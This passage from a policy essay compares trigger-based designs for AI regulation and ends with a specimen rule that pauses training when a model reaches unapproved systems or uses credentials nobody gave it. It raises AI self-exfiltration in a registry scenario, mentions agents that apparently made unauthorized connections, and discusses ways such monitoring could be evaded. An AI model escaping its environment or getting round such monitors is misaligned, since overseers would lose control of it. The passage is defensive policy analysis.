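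An independent examination can provide the evidence for ending a stop. Suppose the single test above flags a run, and independent examiners then check it with a method that finds 90 percent of real problems and wrongly reports a problem in 1 percent of safe runs. If they find nothing, the chance that the run is dangerous falls from 9 percent to about 1 percent. That may be low enough to restart when the possible harm is modest. But it's still about ten times the chance for an average run, so if the possible harm is catastrophic, a second examination would be worth the delay.

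A deadline for reviewing a stop should force a decision without deciding the outcome. If a run restarts automatically after 14 days, its developer can simply wait. If it stays stopped until an official acts, a slow or hostile official can block it indefinitely. A rule can avoid both problems by letting the run restart if the regulator raises no objection within a fixed time after the developer submits the required evidence.

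The rule should also have an end date, since the signal may stop being useful. Before that date, the regulator should publish how many alarms were false and how many dangers the rule missed, so that legislators can judge it. Any changes they make shouldn't apply to a pause already in progress. Otherwise a company in the middle of an expensive pause would have a strong reason to lobby for a weaker rule.

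### Laws that change by themselves

Most AI laws leave later changes to legislators or officials. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes that legislatures write the changes into the law in advance, like branches of a decision tree. If AI destroyed jobs, the law would bring in extra unemployment benefits or higher taxes on the rich. If employment grew, workers would get better sick leave and companies would lose some subsidies. Sliding scales would set the size of each response. For example, taxes on the rich might rise with inequality.

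Companies would know in advance what each outcome would bring. Skladany also hopes that writing the branches would make politicians think through possibilities they now avoid.

Published statistics could trigger the employment branches, as they do for some unemployment benefits. Other branches would need somebody's judgment. For example, Skladany would restrict children's access to AI if it harmed their education, and spend more public money on AI in schools if it helped. Studies would probably disagree, so an official would have to declare which branch applied. Legislators would also have to agree on policy for several futures at once, which could be harder than agreeing on policy for one. Skladany points out that they could amend the law at any time, which keeps it flexible but makes its promise of stability less believable.

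### Waiting until compliance is cheap

A law can also take effect on a condition unrelated to danger. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) proposes "automatability triggers", which start a duty only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. The proposal responds to the worry that early laws cost too much, especially for small companies. O'Keefe and Frazier are lawyers who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate about how strictly to regulate AI.

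Their example is a bill that would fine anyone who exported certain models' weights without permission. It would cover a model that cost more than $10 million in compute to train and that could raise an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50 percent or halve the cost of doing so. Human experts now do much of the work of testing for this. The law would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test existed that

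- wrongly flagged no more than 1 percent of the models the law doesn't cover, and missed no more than 1 percent of those it does;
- cost no more than $10,000 per model and was available to every company on fair terms; and
- produced a summary that a person could check.

This is a demanding standard, but here too, most flags can be wrong when the danger is rare. If 1 in 1,000 of the models tested were really covered, a tool with false positive and false negative rates of 1 percent would be wrong about roughly 10 of every 11 models it flagged. If 1 in 10 were covered, which is more plausible for models this expensive, over 90 percent of its flags would be right.

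O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a model could become dangerous before an automated test for the danger exists. In their example, a company could lawfully send a model that helps people make pathogens to anyone in the world because nobody had yet built a cheap way to recognize such a model, and no later law could get the weights back. They also warn that a malicious developer could use the automated test to train a model to engineer pathogens. An automatability trigger is therefore a poor choice for rules meant to prevent permanent harm, but it could work well for paperwork such as transparency reports. It can't reduce the burden of a required wait, such as a six-month delay before releasing a model's weights.

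A final start date would limit the risk of acting too late. The EU recently considered a rule with one. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as in education and employment, were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains the Commission's proposal to start the requirements six months after it decided that enough support was available, or 12 months after for AI in certain regulated products. Without such a decision, the requirements would begin on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028, for AI in those products.

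CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* objected that this left businesses with a "moving target", because the Commission could start the clock at any time. In March 2026 the Parliament voted 569 to 45 for fixed dates instead, "to ensure predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final law kept the Commission's two latest dates and dropped the condition, which gave companies certainty but ruled out an earlier start.

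The Commission's trigger would have depended on a decision by the Commission itself, so companies couldn't have worked out the start date from a public number. The vote is therefore better evidence against triggers that an official controls than against triggers in general.

### A registry of plans

Mengesha's registry of if-then plans, the Scenario Response Registry, would let companies and agencies choose their own triggers. An independent panel with rotating members would describe possible emergencies. One might be a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. Participants would file their plans for these emergencies, including the staff and money they have set aside.

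The registry's staff would compare the plans during the drill to catch problems before an attack. They might find, for instance, that an AI company was counting on a cloud provider to cut off an escaped model, while the provider planned to wait for a government order. The public could see the scenarios, but sensitive plans would go only to those who needed them.

Participants with good plans might get access to public computing power or government contracts, and those with weak plans might face more audits. But a company could file an impressive plan that it had no ability or intention to carry out. Mengesha recognizes this risk, as well as the risk that companies could persuade the panel to leave out awkward scenarios. Regular exercises would expose some empty plans, especially if companies had to actually shut something down rather than just discuss it.

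The registry is easier to start than most of the other designs. Mengesha thinks a first version needs only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review the plans, and regular exercises. But companies choose their own triggers, and the registry alone can't make them choose strict ones.

### The EU's power to revise its own law

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, and broader parts of the law every four years. The law also names developments that could justify a revision, such as technological breakthroughs or new risks to health. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) criticizes the law for saying that the Commission "may" propose changes on these grounds instead of "shall". Even "shall, if necessary" would leave the Commission almost as free, because the Commission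 would decide what was necessary.

*Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026) compares eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 on 14 measures of how well they can adapt. In all eight, only the Commission can start a revision. The AI Act does better than most on other measures. It is one of two laws that define indicators for judging how well they are working, and it created a board that can recommend changes.

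Schrepel would make a review compulsory when an indicator, such as the number of harmful incidents, passed a set level. Countries with at least 35 percent of the EU's population could also demand one. At each scheduled review, regulators would have to propose a specific change or explain why none was needed, much as bank supervisors must explain their decisions on capital buffers. Schrepel argues that this is compatible with legal certainty, because companies would know what triggers a review and how changes happen. One weakness is that indicators could miss some of the harm that regulation does, because regulators can count incidents but not the products that a strict rule kept companies from developing.

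The EU's record in 2026 gives Schrepel's criticism some support. Less than two years after the AI Act entered into force, lawmakers banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, citing how widely people were using such systems. But they have left the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold alone, although the methods for training powerful models have changed. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, also complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the changes should have gone through the process that Article 112 already provided. A duty to propose a change or give reasons would at least have forced a public answer about the compute threshold. It wouldn't have guaranteed a new threshold, and a change to the main text of the Act would still need the agreement of the Parliament and the member states.

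### The case for open standards

Each of these designs depends on somebody naming the right signal in advance. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser doubt that people understand AI well enough to do that. In the early days of steam trains, they write, authorities worried that passengers would die from lack of oxygen at more than 20 miles an hour, and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. A trigger based on speed would have produced constant false alarms and missed the explosions. An open standard, such as a duty to run trains with reasonable care, would have covered both.

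Kolt and colleagues also think that open standards and regulators' discretion may, on balance, be better than rules that specify what information must lead to action. An official can respond to a combination of warning signs that the people who wrote a trigger didn't anticipate.

But broad wording doesn't cover every surprise. The first draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by purpose, and Schrepel points out that no flexible reading of it could have covered general-purpose models. Lawmakers could add the missing provisions fairly easily only because the law had not yet passed.

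Open standards also depend on officials who notice a problem and are willing to act. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that even regulators with good information find it hard to decide what it means and whether to respond. British bank supervisors acted in March 2020, when the emergency was obvious, but OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue in June 2026 after correctly identifying an alert. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want regulators to keep learning and adjusting, but note that institutions tend to favor stability, so rules often stay in place after the evidence has changed.

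A law can use a trigger to set the minimum response and an open standard to let officials go further. The trigger protects against delay in the cases lawmakers foresaw, and the standard lets officials deal with the cases they didn't. This works less well if officials treat the fact that a trigger hasn't been met as proof of safety, so the law should state that it isn't.

### A specimen trigger

The rule below is an illustration. No government or company has adopted it, and its numbers are guesses that a regulator would have to test.

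**Illustration: unauthorized access during AI training or testing**

1. **Coverage.** The rule applies to any developer training or testing a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or a model trained on such a model's outputs.
2. **Signal.** The developer records every network connection and every use of a password or access key. Neither the model nor the team running the job can alter the records, and an outside auditor receives a copy as they are made.
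3. **Trigger.** The model connects to a system that isn't on the job's approved list, or uses a password or key that nobody gave it. It doesn't matter whether this does any harm or happens during a test. A gap of more than 10 minutes in the records also counts.
4. **First response.** An automatic system pauses the job and cuts its network access within 10 minutes. If that fails, on-call staff stop the job by hand within the next 20 minutes.
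5. **Review.** Within 24 hours, a reviewer from outside the team decides whether the alarm was false. If it was, the job may restart once the reviewer has recorded the reasons. If not, or if the reviewer is unsure, the job stays paused and the developer reports to the regulator within 72 hours of the trigger.
6. **Release.** The developer must explain how the model got access, search its other jobs for the same behavior and close the route. Independent testers must then spend at least 100 hours trying to get out of the repaired environment and fail. The job may restart 14 days after the regulator receives this evidence, unless the regulator objects in writing and says what is missing. The developer can appeal to a court.
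7. **Override.** The developer may extend a pause but not shorten it. The regulator may allow work that is needed to find the fault or prevent a greater harm, and must publish its reasons within 30 days.
8. **Penalties.** A developer that disables the monitor, alters the records or hides an alarm pays at least ten times what the pause would have cost. It pays no fine for an alarm that it reports on time.
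9. **Expiry.** The regulator publishes the number of alarms, false alarms and known misses every year. The rule ends after three years unless the legislature renews it. Changes don't apply to a pause already in progress.

The rule would probably have stopped OpenAI's agents in May 2026, but it could fail in other ways. A model could do damage through a system on the approved list, such as a public software library, without triggering an alarm. If a company ran 2,000 jobs a day and one in 1,000 made a harmless connection that staff had forgotten to list, it would have two false alarms a day. Staff might respond by approving far more connections than the jobs need, which would make the trigger useless even though the company was still following the rule.

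The release condition depends on enough skilled independent testers, and 100 hours might be too few to find a route that a more capable model would discover. An understaffed regulator could let the 14 days pass without reading the evidence. The rule also doesn't cover a model that is dangerous without leaving its environment, such as one that gives a user instructions for a weapon. Nor does it cover developers in countries that haven't adopted the rule.
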